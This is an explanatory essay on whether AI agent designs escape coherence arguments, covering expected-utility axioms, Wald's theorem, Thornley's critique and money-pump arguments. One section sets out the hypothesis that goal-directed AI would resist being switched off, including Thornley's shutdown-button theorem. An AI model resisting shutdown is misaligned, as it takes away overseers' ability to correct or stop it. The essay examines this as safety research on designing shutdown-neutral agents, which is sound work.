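# What counts as evidence that an agent design escapes coherence arguments

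## The coherence argument and what escaping it would mean

Coherence arguments, which appear in decision theory and AI safety research, start from the observation that some patterns of choice lead an agent to give up things it values and get nothing back. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a single numerical measure of value. Since about 2007, researchers concerned about advanced AI have used this conclusion to predict how such systems will behave before anyone has built them. Critics reply that an agent could avoid the losses without maximizing expected utility, and they cite theorems, hand-built agents, trained agents and measurements of language models. Judging whether any of these is an escape requires a fairly exact statement of the argument, which takes a little decision theory.

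### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

An agent weakly prefers X to Y, in symbols X ≽ Y, if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and it is indifferent (X ∼ Y) if both hold. Writers on AI usually infer preferences from choices. In *Coherence theorems*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, an agent prefers one pizza topping to another if it takes the slice with the first topping when it could have either slice. The agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome, and pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

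A utility function u gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. Suppose an agent with utilities u($0) = 0, u($40) = 0.6 and u($100) = 1 must choose between $40 for certain and a fair coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. That is less than 0.6, so the agent takes the $40, although the toss pays $50 on average. The utilities represent only how the agent trades outcomes against each other under risk, so multiplying them all by ten or adding three to each changes none of its choices.

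John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent is representable as an expected utility maximizer exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p above 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
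- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, with pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A small enough risk of the worst outcome never outweighs the chance of the best, and a large enough risk always does.

An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, though it looks like the most harmless of the four because an agent facing two options has to do something. Suppose someone cannot decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. If she were indifferent, an extra ten euros a year from the Lisbon employer would settle the matter, but for most people in her position it wouldn't. She has a preferential gap between the jobs. If we call the jobs X and Y, neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds, so her preferences violate completeness.

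This small-improvement test relies on transitivity. Let A⁺ be a slightly better version of A, so that A⁺ ≻ A. If an agent with transitive preferences is indifferent between A and B, it must prefer A⁺ to B. So if it has no strict preference between A and B, and still has none between A⁺ and B, it is not indifferent between A and B. A single choice between A and B would not reveal this, because the agent might choose at random whether or not it is indifferent.

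### The argument from needless loss

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company worked on self-improving software, brought these ideas into the discussion of AI risk. The abstract of Omohundro (2007), *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, already contains the main thesis that self-improvement pushes systems toward the architecture of von Neumann's economics. In a talk that year, which he published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro explained that he did not simply start from the axioms because he saw little reason to expect a machine with a complicated history to satisfy a list of conditions that economists find reasonable. He thought it a stronger argument that violating them will make the machine lose something. He therefore recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", places where an agent uses up resources with no benefit from its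 own point of view. Any computation or physical work uses the resources he had in mind, which are space, time, matter and free energy, so waste matters whatever the agent's goal is.

Omohundro's standard example is a circular preference. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive around the bay, using up time and fuel, and end where it began. Similarly, a bookmaker can offer an inconsistent agent a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome. According to Omohundro, an agent free of all such vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its goals and a separate probability distribution for its beliefs. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, makes the same claim in the form that later writers repeated, that any agent must act as if it maximizes expected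 utility or be open to exploitation.

Omohundro also had to explain why machines would remove their vulnerabilities when people have not, and his answer was foresight. He described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny cars. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can search for flaws before a rival finds them, and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix.

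Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, gave the argument its best-known statement in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His version relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is one where some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In one of his examples, which involves no obvious circle of preferences, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she had not traded at all. This is a mistake however much Alice likes oranges, and no fixed rate of exchange between the two fruits would make sense of all three trades. Yudkowsky holds that a large family of theorems shows the same thing in different ways, and that no rival to expected utility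 has comparable support. He notes in a footnote that his own demonstrations are not proofs, but intuitive grounds for thinking that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

Yudkowsky's claim about machines is more guarded than Omohundro's. His 2015 Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* grants that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any real agent. It predicts that such agents will look coherent to us, in that humans should be unable to point to any significant incoherence in advance. If people can easily foresee a system wasting money, then its programmers, its training process or the system itself can easily detect the problem in advance too, and one of them will stop it.

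Researchers still use the coherence argument. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) writes that one reason to model agents as utility maximizers is that exploitable inconsistencies are selected against. He adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into training from the start. But he considers the model's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

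The argument has three premises. The first is that an agent that violates the axioms is exploitable, meaning that some series of choices would lead it to a sure loss. The second is that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable, because people and market pressures will push hard to make it competent, and exploitability gets in the way of competence. Together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, these two premises imply that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility. The third premise is that knowing this tells us something useful about what the AI will do. The conclusion follows without the third premise, but nobody would care about the conclusion if that premise were false.

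Each premise can fail on its own. Violating any of the four axioms has to make an agent exploitable, but the taxi rides and pizza slices illustrate only transitivity, and Yudkowsky adds a case about independence. Neither his essay nor Omohundro's talks contain an example in which an agent loses anything because of a preferential gap, which partly explains why so many proposed escapes begin with such gaps. The premise about avoiding exploitation can fail because a developer might gain more from other work than from removing every inconsistency, especially where no one is in a position to exploit the agent. The premise about usefulness requires some limit on which utility functions we may attribute to the agent, since without one almost any behavior fits some utility function.

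### Why the conclusion matters

Omohundro argued that a system that turns resources into expected utility has reason to use them efficiently, acquire more of them, look for new ways to reach its goals, and keep itself running. A robot that cares only about winning chess games can't win any while switched off, so Omohundro expected it to resist being switched off, even though no programmer intended that. Others conclude more generally that advanced AI will be goal-directed, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behavior. Grace defends the weaker view that there is a force in that direction.

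The philosopher Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind Thornley's theorem, which include transitivity and a lack of concern for button-tampering as such. Under those assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent a press. An agent with the opposite preference will try to get itself shut down.

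Complete preferences make it hard to design a system that cares about its task but has no motive to resist shutdown. Suppose a factory system is indifferent between shutting down now and making ten more widgets. If it likes widgets, it must prefer making eleven to shutting down, which gives it a motive to protect itself. A system with a preferential gap between shutting down and carrying on could care about the number of widgets without having that motive. This is why some safety researchers want the coherence argument to fail. The title of a 2025 paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, names two departures from the argument's assumptions. Incomplete preferences leave gaps in the ranking. Non-Archimedean utilities break continuity by giving some values so much more weight than others that no amount of the lesser makes up for a loss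 of the greater.

Even if the coherence argument is sound, how much danger follows is a separate dispute. Thorstad objects that an agent may also value human welfare or human wishes, and that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals. Showing that an agent would generally resist shutdown therefore does not show that it would resist in the cases where doing so would be disastrous.

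### Three claims under one name

Discussions of coherence easily confuse three claims. The oldest is the normative claim that a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms. Philosophers and economists have argued over it for decades, and some have doubted the completeness axiom. Robert Aumann, who helped develop the modern theory, wrote of completeness that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", a remark that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes.

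Forecasters need to know whether advanced agents will in fact satisfy the axioms. That depends on training methods, the computation required and what competitors can exploit, and only indirectly on the norms of rationality. A trained system may keep avoiding losses in a certain way even if a philosopher shows that doing so is irrational.

Another claim is that an observer can describe an agent as if it satisfied the axioms, which leaves open how the agent works internally. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who accepts every proposal that saves lives for less than $500,000 each and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, with no proposals in between. Any price per life between those two figures fits Robert's decisions, though he may find it repugnant to think of a price at all. Failing to find that number in his head, or a utility function in a neural network, would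 not refute this kind of description. But we also learn little from such a description because, as AI Impacts points out, any record of behavior is consistent with a utility function that rates that record above all others.

An escape from the coherence argument is chiefly a challenge to the forecasting claim, though the as-if claim decides what counts as a violation.

### What an escape would have to show

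Yudkowsky leaves no room for an escape in his 2017 essay, where he writes that an agent nobody can view as an expected utility maximizer is always using dominated strategies. He is more cautious in his 2015 Arbital entry, where he expects with high probability that at least some designs for highly optimized minds depart from the pattern, simply because so many designs are possible. He also names a few loopholes, including an incoherence so harmless to the agent that removing it would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. A critic needs a design that fits such a loophole and is still the sort of system the argument was about, a requirement that amounts to five tests.

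1. The design violates at least one of the four axioms. If it satisfies them all, von Neumann and Morgenstern's result already makes it representable as an expected utility maximizer.
2. It avoids dominated strategies. An agent that breaks an axiom and pays for it is exactly what Omohundro and Yudkowsky predicted.
3. It stays competent at the tasks it is for, because an agent can avoid every bad trade by refusing to trade, and nobody forecast that inert machines would maximize anything.
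4. It keeps its preferences over time, since an agent that rewrites itself into an expected utility maximizer, or drifts into acting like one as its choices pile up (a process known as trammelling), has only postponed the conclusion.
5. It does all this on a description of outcomes fixed in advance. Otherwise a defender can explain away any violation by counting a mushroom pizza at noon and a mushroom pizza at one o'clock as different outcomes, and a critic can manufacture violations by lumping together things the agent tells apart.

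The tests are harder to pass together than one at a time. A rock passes the second and fails the third. AI Impacts makes the related point that the arguments don't apply to things without preferences that their own choices could thwart. Arbital itself raises the harder case of a system that gets its power from enormous computing resources applied to fixed algorithms, and whose makers somehow prevent it from modifying itself or building successors. Such a system might be both capable and predictably incoherent. But it would stay incoherent only as long as the restraints held, and if it could see what it was losing by being incoherent, it would have a reason to get around them.

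## What the mathematical theorems prove

Yudkowsky claims that a large family of theorems supports expected utility. Most of these published theorems are representation theorems, which prove that some utility function describes an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences meet certain axioms. The coherence argument requires a different result, one connecting failure to maximize expected utility with choosing a dominated strategy.

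### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities in every lottery. They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The easy half of the proof goes from the utility function to the axioms. An agent that ranks lotteries by a number has complete and transitive preferences, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. Independence and continuity follow from simple arithmetic with averages.

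We can also build a utility scale from preferences. Take the agent from the earlier example, whose utility for $40 was 0.6, and suppose that $100 is the best outcome it can get and $0 the worst. We assign these utilities of 1 and 0. To find the utility of $40, we offer the agent either $40 for certain or a gamble that pays $100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. When p is tiny the agent prefers the $40, and when p is nearly 1 it prefers the gamble. Continuity implies that at some p in between it prefers neither, and completeness implies that it is then indifferent. Independence implies that a larger chance of the better prize is always better, so there is only one such p. A utility of 0.6 for $40 means only that this agent is indifferent when p is 0.6.

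If a lottery yields $40 or $100 with equal probability, independence lets us replace the $40 with a 60% chance of $100, which the agent likes exactly as much. Every branch then ends in $100 or nothing, and the total chance of $100 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. We can reduce any lottery to a chance of the best outcome in this way. The agent prefers the larger chance, so by transitivity it ranks the original lotteries in the same order.

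The construction fails if the agent has a preferential gap, because then no single number is the utility of $40. For example, the agent might prefer $40 to the gamble when p is below 0.5, prefer the gamble when p is above 0.7, and have no preference in between.

The proof doesn't involve trades, rivals or losses, so if an agent breaks an axiom, we can conclude that no utility function represents its preferences, but not that it will ever regret anything. The theorem also concerns preferences over every possible lottery, while an observer sees only a finite number of choices. Other theorems cover that case.

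### Where the probabilities come from

Agents rarely know the probabilities of the outcomes they face. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices. Suppose an agent would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads, but would rather win it if two tosses give at least one head than if it rains. It then treats rain as having a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, and finer comparisons narrow the range. Savage's axioms keep such comparisons consistent. For example, the size of the prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. An agent that satisfies all the axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility with one probability function and one utility function. However, the first axiom still assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of everything it could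 do, and this assumption causes most of the trouble for the coherence argument.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected probability with guaranteed loss in the 1930s. Suppose an agent considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. An agent is open to one exactly when the prices it considers fair break the rules of probability. A related argument shows that an agent is open to a Dutch book spread over time if it plans to revise its beliefs by anything other than the standard rule, conditionalization.

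These results do connect inconsistency to loss, but the inconsistency is in the agent's beliefs. An agent can have consistent probabilities for rain and still have the circular preferences that keep Omohundro's driver going around the bay. The argument also treats degrees of belief as prices at which the agent will take either side of any bet. In *Complete Class*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2018) objects that believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it. He thinks Dutch books illustrate inconsistency well enough but don't give an agent a practical reason to avoid it, since they rely on hypothetical bets rather than the decisions it faces. He prefers a theorem by Abraham Wald, which shows that a policy is bad by identifying a better one for the same problem.

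### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Wald studied how to choose a policy when the payoff depends on a state of the world that the agent does not know. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, and it has one expected payoff for each state. Suppose there are two states and three policies, with expected payoffs of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1).

Neither (4, 0) nor (0, 4) dominates the cautious policy (1, 1), since each has a payoff of 0 in one of the states. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected payoff is 2 in either state, and this mixed policy, (2, 2), dominates (1, 1).

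Suppose instead that the agent starts with a prior, a probability for each state before it observes anything. If it gives the first state probability p, the three policies have expected payoffs of 4p, 4(1 − p) and 1. At least one of the first two is 2 or more, so no prior makes (1, 1) the best choice. Wald's theorem generalizes this. With finitely many states and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected payoff for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

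Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, uses a drawing to show where the prior comes from. Each policy is a point, with its payoff in the first state on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the second on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies yields the points on the line between them, so the agent can reach any point in the triangle with corners (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). The undominated points are those on the edge from (4, 0) to (0, 4), because from anywhere else in the triangle the agent could move up, to the right, or both. For a prior that gives the first state probability p, all points with the same expected payoff lie on a line with slope −p/(1 − p). As that line slides up and to the right, the last points it touches in the triangle are the best policies for that prior.

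To find a prior for an undominated policy, we start with all the points that would dominate it if the agent could reach them. The region they form and the region the agent can reach both have no dents, and they don't overlap, so a straight line fits between them. The slope of this line gives the prior. For (2, 2), the line runs along the edge of the triangle and has slope −1, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2 for each state. Conversely, if a policy is best for a prior that gives every state positive probability, nothing can dominate it, because a dominating policy would have a higher expected payoff. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington, proves this in a few lines.

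The prior in this theorem need not be anything the agent believes. If we add a policy that pays (3, 3), it is best for every p from 1/4 to 3/4. An agent that chooses it could have any of those priors, or could have chosen it in some other way. In the discussion under Demski's essay, the commenter jessicata made the same point about groups. Any bargain in which no one can gain without hurting someone else can be rationalized afterwards as maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities, though the members may have reached it by a different procedure. She added that this is also a criticism of Bayesianism, and Demski basically agreed.

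She also found a mistake in his original statement of the theorem. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and an agent must announce a probability of heads and loses the square of its error. Announcing 0 is undominated, since every other announcement does worse if the coin always lands tails. But an agent that gave the always-heads coin even a small probability would announce that probability instead of 0. So when there are infinitely many possible actions, some undominated policies are optimal only under priors that give some state zero probability. Such an agent still maximizes expected utility, though with a dogmatic prior, so this is little help to someone looking for an escape from coherence arguments.

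It matters more for the coherence argument that Wald's theorem begins with payoffs that are already numbers. To say that the coin toss is worth 2 in each state, we have to assume that an even chance of 4 or 0 is as good as 2 for certain. That is true of utilities on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, but Wald's theorem does not supply the scale. Demski tries to assume less. He starts with a ranking of the policies within each state, and sketches an argument that independence follows from avoiding dominated policies if coin tosses count as part of the state. We can also drop continuity if we let some utilities be infinite. But he still needs the ranking within each state, and an agent that cannot compare two outcomes even when it knows the state does not have a complete one.

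Even where the theorem applies, swapping a dominated policy for an undominated one need not be an improvement. An agent that gives up (1, 1) for (4, 0) is worse off if the world is in the second state. Rougier notes that statisticians sometimes keep using a rule they know is dominated, and can defend this by saying that they do not know which rule dominates it. Maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable, is still the leading method in large areas of applied statistics, even though another estimator dominates it in a well-known case called Stein's paradox. Rougier also adds the condition that the rules being compared take about the same resources to compute. These points count against the premise that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, because even competent people who know the theorem sometimes find that looking for a better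 rule takes more effort than it is worth.

### Thornley's survey and the replies

Writers on AI risk have cited all of these results as coherence theorems. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined each and concluded that none supports the first premise of the coherence argument. He looked for a proof that any agent not representable as an expected utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's, and a similar one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern beliefs, as does a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox that derives the rules of probability without any bets. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

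When a critic asked for more detail, Thornley went through the proof of Wald's theorem to find where it stops applying to an agent with preferential gaps. The proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, treats these lists as points, and derives a prior from a line that separates the points. An agent with incomplete preferences has no real-valued utility function, so its policies can't be represented as lists of numbers and the proof can't derive a prior.

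Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper. He thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness and so confused transitivity with having no cycles. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but have a preferential gap between A and C. Its preferences are not transitive, but they are not circular either, so the example of the taxi ride around the bay does not apply to it. Thornley also thinks the missing theorem is provably false, because an agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies by keeping track of the options it has turned down.

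Several readers objected to the title. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, called it "just straightforwardly wrong". He uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property, so he counts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as one. He argued that by Thornley's standard, one could also say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't hold for every voting system. Thornley answered that people may use the term as they like, but that the theorems still don't establish the premise under the broad definition.

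Habryka is right that a theorem is still a theorem where its assumptions fail. But Thornley did not invent the narrow definition of a coherence theorem. Arbital describes coherence theorems, broadly speaking, as showing that an agent whose behavior fits no consistent preference ordering must be using dominated strategies. Only theorems of this kind could support the coherence argument.

Another critic proposed to supply the missing assumptions. If a trader can exploit any agent that violates transitivity or completeness, combining that fact with Wald's theorem gives a coherence theorem in Thornley's own sense. This is the right kind of repair, but the critic thereby accepts that Wald's theorem is not enough by itself, and the repair depends on whether the added money pumps work. Thornley denies that any money pump forces an agent to have complete preferences.

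A different objection, from the commenters Charlie Steiner and Lucius, was that decision theory is only about behavior. They argued that an agent that remembers its past choices and stays consistent with them will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete, whatever its internal workings. Thornley replied that we can't tell whether an agent is wasting anything until we say what its preferences are about. Suppose an agent keeps paying to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavors, it is losing money and we can expect it to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants.

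The theorems can still be informative when an axiom fails. One commenter suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences might behave as if it rolled a die before each game to pick a utility function, and maximized that function until the game ended. It would prefer X to Y only if every function on the die ranked X higher. Thornley said that this roughly matched a known theorem. The agent that could not place $40 between 0.5 and 0.7 is a simple case. One of its utility functions gives $40 the value 0.5, another gives it 0.7, and the agent has a preferential gap wherever the two rank options differently. Within a game it plays like an expected utility maximizer, so it doesn't take a dominated strategy in that game, even though no single utility function captures its preferences.

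### Two attempts at a better theorem

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to show what coherence requires without referring to trades or bookmakers. He starts with a computer program that stores results in a table. Suppose the table holds the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, and three consecutive entries are 3, 5 and 11. We know that something is wrong without looking at the rest of the table, because 3 + 5 is not 11.

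An agent that plans ahead can store a value for each situation it might reach, and these values can be checked in a similar way. In Wentworth's example, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number counts. On each turn, the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if 5 divides it, or apply a fourth operation that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. From 23, these lead to 25, 22, 23 (unchanged because 5 does not divide it) or 70. The value of holding 23 at step 5 must therefore equal the highest of the values of holding 25, 22, 23 or 70 at step 6. This Bellman equation must hold whatever the final numbers are worth, so an observer could use it to test a system without knowing its goal. If the stored values fail the test, they are not the correct values for any utility function over final outcomes.

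Many systems have no such table, so Wentworth also considers policies directly. A system might always swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If it chooses at random between equally good options, each reliable swap shows a strict preference, and a cookie would have to be worth more than itself. If it can settle ties in any way, there is no contradiction, but the three foods must have the same value, though the system could still have preferences about something else.

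In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) prove a theorem that uses the second way of treating ties. They assume that the world moves from state to state in discrete steps, that the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, that the agent knows which state it is in, and that only the final state has value. Under these assumptions, some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values, which gives every final state the same value.

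The simplest example is an agent that can move to any of three rooms at each step and always stays where it is. It stays in the red room when it could move to the green or blue one, so if its policy is optimal, red must be at least as good as either. The same reasoning applies when it starts in green or blue, so all three rooms must be equally good and the agent has no reason to prefer ending up in any one of them.

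Wentworth and Lorell generalize this by working backwards from the end, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state reachable from it. Suppose a policy moves to A from one state when it could have moved to B, and at the same step moves to B from another state when it could have moved to A. An optimal policy does this only if A and B are equally valuable, so the final states it reaches from A and B must be equally valuable too. If such equalities link all the final states together, the policy is optimal only for the trivial values. If they don't, we can sort the final states into groups of equal value. No cycle of preferences can run between the groups, because a cycle would have merged them, so we can number them in order. These numbers are a nontrivial set of values for which the policy is optimal. The theorem therefore identifies exactly which policies are incoherent.

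The theorem needs the restriction to final states. If the agent could also get rewards along the way, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding each thing it does, and the theorem would rule nothing out. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence constrains agents that aim at distant results but barely constrains those that mainly care about what they are doing now. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier essay pointed out that many agents care about both. For example, a person may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act with honor and integrity at every step. Another commenter noted that the check depends on the environment. If no state ever recurs and only one path connects any two states, the agent never faces the same choice twice, and every policy passes.

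Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. Random events would be easy to add, but the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, as actual AI systems nearly always are. Wentworth and Lorell expect the result to extend to policies that are only approximately optimal.

Thornley was looking for a theorem about dominated strategies, but this one shows that an incoherent policy isn't steering consistently toward any final state. Whether the agent would count that as a loss depends on what it wants. The agent that never leaves its room is not optimal for any nontrivial values, but it may not have lost anything. If it has preferential gaps between red, green and blue, there was no room it would have preferred to the one it ended up in. Wentworth and Lorell define coherence in terms of revealed preferences, the ones we read off from choices,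 so for them a gap that never shows up in behavior doesn't count. That definition is reasonable if the aim is to predict behavior.

### From proofs to predictions

By the end of the argument over Thornley's survey, hardly anyone disputed the theorems. Habryka thought complete preferences were quite a reasonable assumption and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system without them. Another participant suggested a system that would need too many resources to rank every possible trade, one that copies the incomplete values of the humans it learned from, and one whose training makes it do nothing in unfamiliar situations. No theorem can settle whether developers will build such systems, or whether the systems' preferences would stay incomplete. Critics of the coherence argument face the same limit, because a proof that an agent with preferential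 gaps can avoid every dominated strategy does not show that any trained network has such gaps, or that it would act in a way that avoids those strategies.

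## What money-pump arguments show

No theorem leads directly from a broken axiom to a needless loss, so defenders of the coherence argument rely on money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, known in advance, that leaves an agent with less than it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Gustafsson tries to build one for each of the four axioms. He says he succeeds for all but continuity, where he gets close. The pump against circular preferences is the oldest and simplest, and it already raises most of the disputes about the method.

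### The department head's offers

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S. who can choose among three university jobs. Job A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B because the prestige matters more to him than a small difference in salary, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

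The authors' first objection was that Mr. S. can't choose rationally at all, since whichever job he takes, there is another he would rather have. They then imagined a corrupt department head who charges him $25 for each swap to a job he prefers. A single payment is enough to make the point, and we can set it at one dollar. Let A⁻ be job A minus that dollar, and suppose that Mr. S. still prefers A⁻ to B, and C to A⁻. He starts with A, and the department head makes three offers:

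1. Swap A for C. Mr. S. prefers C, so he accepts.
2. Swap C for B. He prefers B, so he accepts.
3. Swap B for A, for one dollar. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he pays.

Mr. S. is back in job A with a dollar less, and the department head can start again. The last swap works only because Mr. S. prefers A to B by some margin. Gustafsson assumes that every strict preference has such a margin, since otherwise an agent could escape the money pump by never being willing to pay for anything.

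People can arrive at circular preferences without being confused. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, X, Y and Z, each with one red, one blue and one green ball. Y has a visibly nicer blue than X, Z a visibly nicer green than Y, and X a visibly nicer red than Z. The other differences in shade are too small for the buyer to see. If he goes by what he can see, he will prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z.

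### Agents that see the trades coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone in Mr. S.'s position "need not act as if he wore blinders". If Mr. S. knows all three offers in advance, he can use backward induction, which means working out what he would do at the last offer and reasoning back to the present. He knows that if he held B, he would pay a dollar for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave him with A⁻, which he likes less than C. So he accepts the free swap from A to C, refuses to swap C for B, and loses nothing.

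In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works against this kind of foresight. The department head now repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses, up to a total of three offers. Mr. S. will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because each swap gives him something he prefers. Suppose he has already swapped A for C. If he then takes B, he will end with A⁻. If he refuses B, he will get the same offer again and end with B. He prefers A⁻, so he takes B. If he has instead refused C, the same reasoning leads him to take C when it is offered again, and he ends with B. At the start, then, accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B. Because he prefers A⁻, he accepts and loses his dollar.

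This reasoning requires Mr. S. to predict what he would do after refusing the first swap, even though it also implies that refusing would be irrational. If he had just chosen irrationally, he might well doubt that his next choices would be rational, and then he could not rely on the prediction. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this problem by changing the order of the offers and ending the dealing as soon as Mr. S. accepts one. He starts with A, and the department head first offers to take a dollar from him and leave him with A. If he refuses, he can swap A for B, and if he refuses that too, he can swap A for C.

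At the last of these offers he would take C. He prefers B to C, so he would take B when it was offered. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore leads to B, and since he prefers A⁻ to B, he pays to keep a job he already had. He needs to trust himself to choose rationally only if his earlier choices were rational. If refusing to pay were rational, he would still be rational when offered B and would accept it. But he prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing to pay was not rational.

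In this "upfront" pump from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, the loss can be as large as we like. If Mr. S.'s preferences stay circular when each job costs him a cent more than the next one, a longer list of offers can make him pay over a million dollars. Each offer adds only a cent to the loss, so he would have to foresee about a hundred million offers.

Other philosophers have tried to avoid backward induction. Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* uses dominance reasoning instead, though Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not find his approach quite satisfactory.

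### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether Mr. S. loses money depends on how he handles a series of choices. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. A naive agent follows the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will keep to that plan later. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when it would otherwise choose differently.

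A naive Mr. S. needs a rule for finding the best plan, because for every job there is another he prefers. Gustafsson uses a rule that excludes an option if some alternative beats both that option and everything it beats. This excludes only A⁻, so Mr. S. may plan to get A, B or C. In the original pump, if he plans to get B, he makes the first two swaps. But once he holds B, he can no longer get A for free, and he pays because he prefers A⁻ to B.

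The table gives the result for each way of choosing, if the resolute Mr. S. plans to keep A.

| Way of choosing | Original pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A⁻ | A⁻ | C |
| Naive | Possibly A⁻ | Possibly A⁻ | B or C |
| Sophisticated | C | A⁻ | A⁻ |
| Resolute | A | A | A |

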